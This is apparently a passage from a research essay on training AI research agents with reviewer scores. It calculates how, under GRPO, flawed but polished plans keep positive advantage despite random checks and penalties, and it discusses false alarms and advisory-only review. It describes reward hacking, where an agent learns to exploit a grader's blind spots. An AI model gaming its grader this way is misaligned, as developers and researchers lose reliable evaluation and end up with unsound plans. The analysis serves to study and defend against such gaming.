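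This calculation can fail under GRPO, because the algorithm divides rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose half the plans in a group of 16 are sound, and the other half are flawed but better polished and score 0.2 higher. In 56% of such groups, no check finds a flaw, and each flawed plan gets an advantage of +1. If a check does find a flaw, the penalty also increases the spread, so the penalized plan's advantage can't fall below −3.9, however large the penalty. Averaged over all such groups, the flawed plans keep an advantage of about +0.5 with a penalty of 2.9, and +0.4 with an unlimited one. Even with an unlimited penalty, the developer would have to check about 23% of plans to remove the flawed plans' average advantage.

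Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the simple formula but makes the rewards very noisy. With a penalty of 5, polishing lowers a flawed plan's reward by 0.15 on average, while the random checks give that reward a standard deviation of about 1.3. The average loss would reach two standard errors only after roughly 300 polished plans. Until then, polishing would raise rewards in some batches and lower them sharply in others, depending on which plans the developer happened to check.

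A check can also condemn sound plans by mistake. If it does so 10% of the time, the penalty has to rise to at least 3.3, because deterrence depends on how much more often the check condemns polished but unsound plans than sound ones. A conventional sound plan then loses 0.03 on average. Unfamiliar designs may attract more false alarms, since model reviewers sometimes mistake convention for validity. If the false alarm rate for ambitious designs is 30%, they lose 0.10 on average, and an agent could learn to avoid them. Letting the agent answer an objection before the penalty applies would help.

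Running the study is a more thorough check, but the penalty should depend on whether the result, positive or negative, could have supported the conclusion, not on whether the method worked.

The time these checks take limits their use during training. If an agent wrote 16 plans for each of the 6,872 machine-learning goals that Goel and colleagues collected, a 10% sample would contain about 11,000 plans. Experts would need more than 8,000 hours to review each sampled plan once, assuming 45 minutes per plan, the time experts in that study had for one comparison. Carrying out the plans would take far longer, as Si and colleagues' study showed. Random checks are more realistic for the smaller number of proposals that an agent submits for actual use. Developers could use the results to decide whether to keep the agent and to find out which flaws their grader misses.

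### Using the review only as advice

Developers could also stop using design reviews as a reward. A reviewer would comment on the proposal, and the agent or a human researcher would decide what to change. No score would reach the training process, so the agent's weights would never adapt to the reviewer's blind spots. The researcher can check a comment such as "the extra data could explain this result", so it is useful even if the reviewer scores plans unreliably.

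A developer can easily turn a reviewer's advice back into a target by accident. An agent that revises until the reviewer has no more complaints is still optimising against the reviewer, and Pan and colleagues found inflated scores in such loops even without any training. Keeping only well-reviewed proposals as examples for the next model has the same effect more slowly. Review stays advisory only if the developer fixes the number of rounds in advance and someone other than the reviewer makes the final decision. In a Registered Report, by contrast, the same review also decides publication.

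A developer who stops using review scores as a reward gives up the improvement that training on them can bring, such as the sounder plans that experts saw from Goel and colleagues' model. The developer would have to find that improvement elsewhere, for example by training on predicted or measured results, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

The choice also depends on how the developer will use the agent. If a researcher reads every proposal and has time to question it, a trained agent with a few bad habits may be more useful than an untrained one. If proposals go straight from the grader to an automated laboratory, nobody will catch flaws the grader misses, so the developer has a much stronger reason to keep at least one reviewer out of training.
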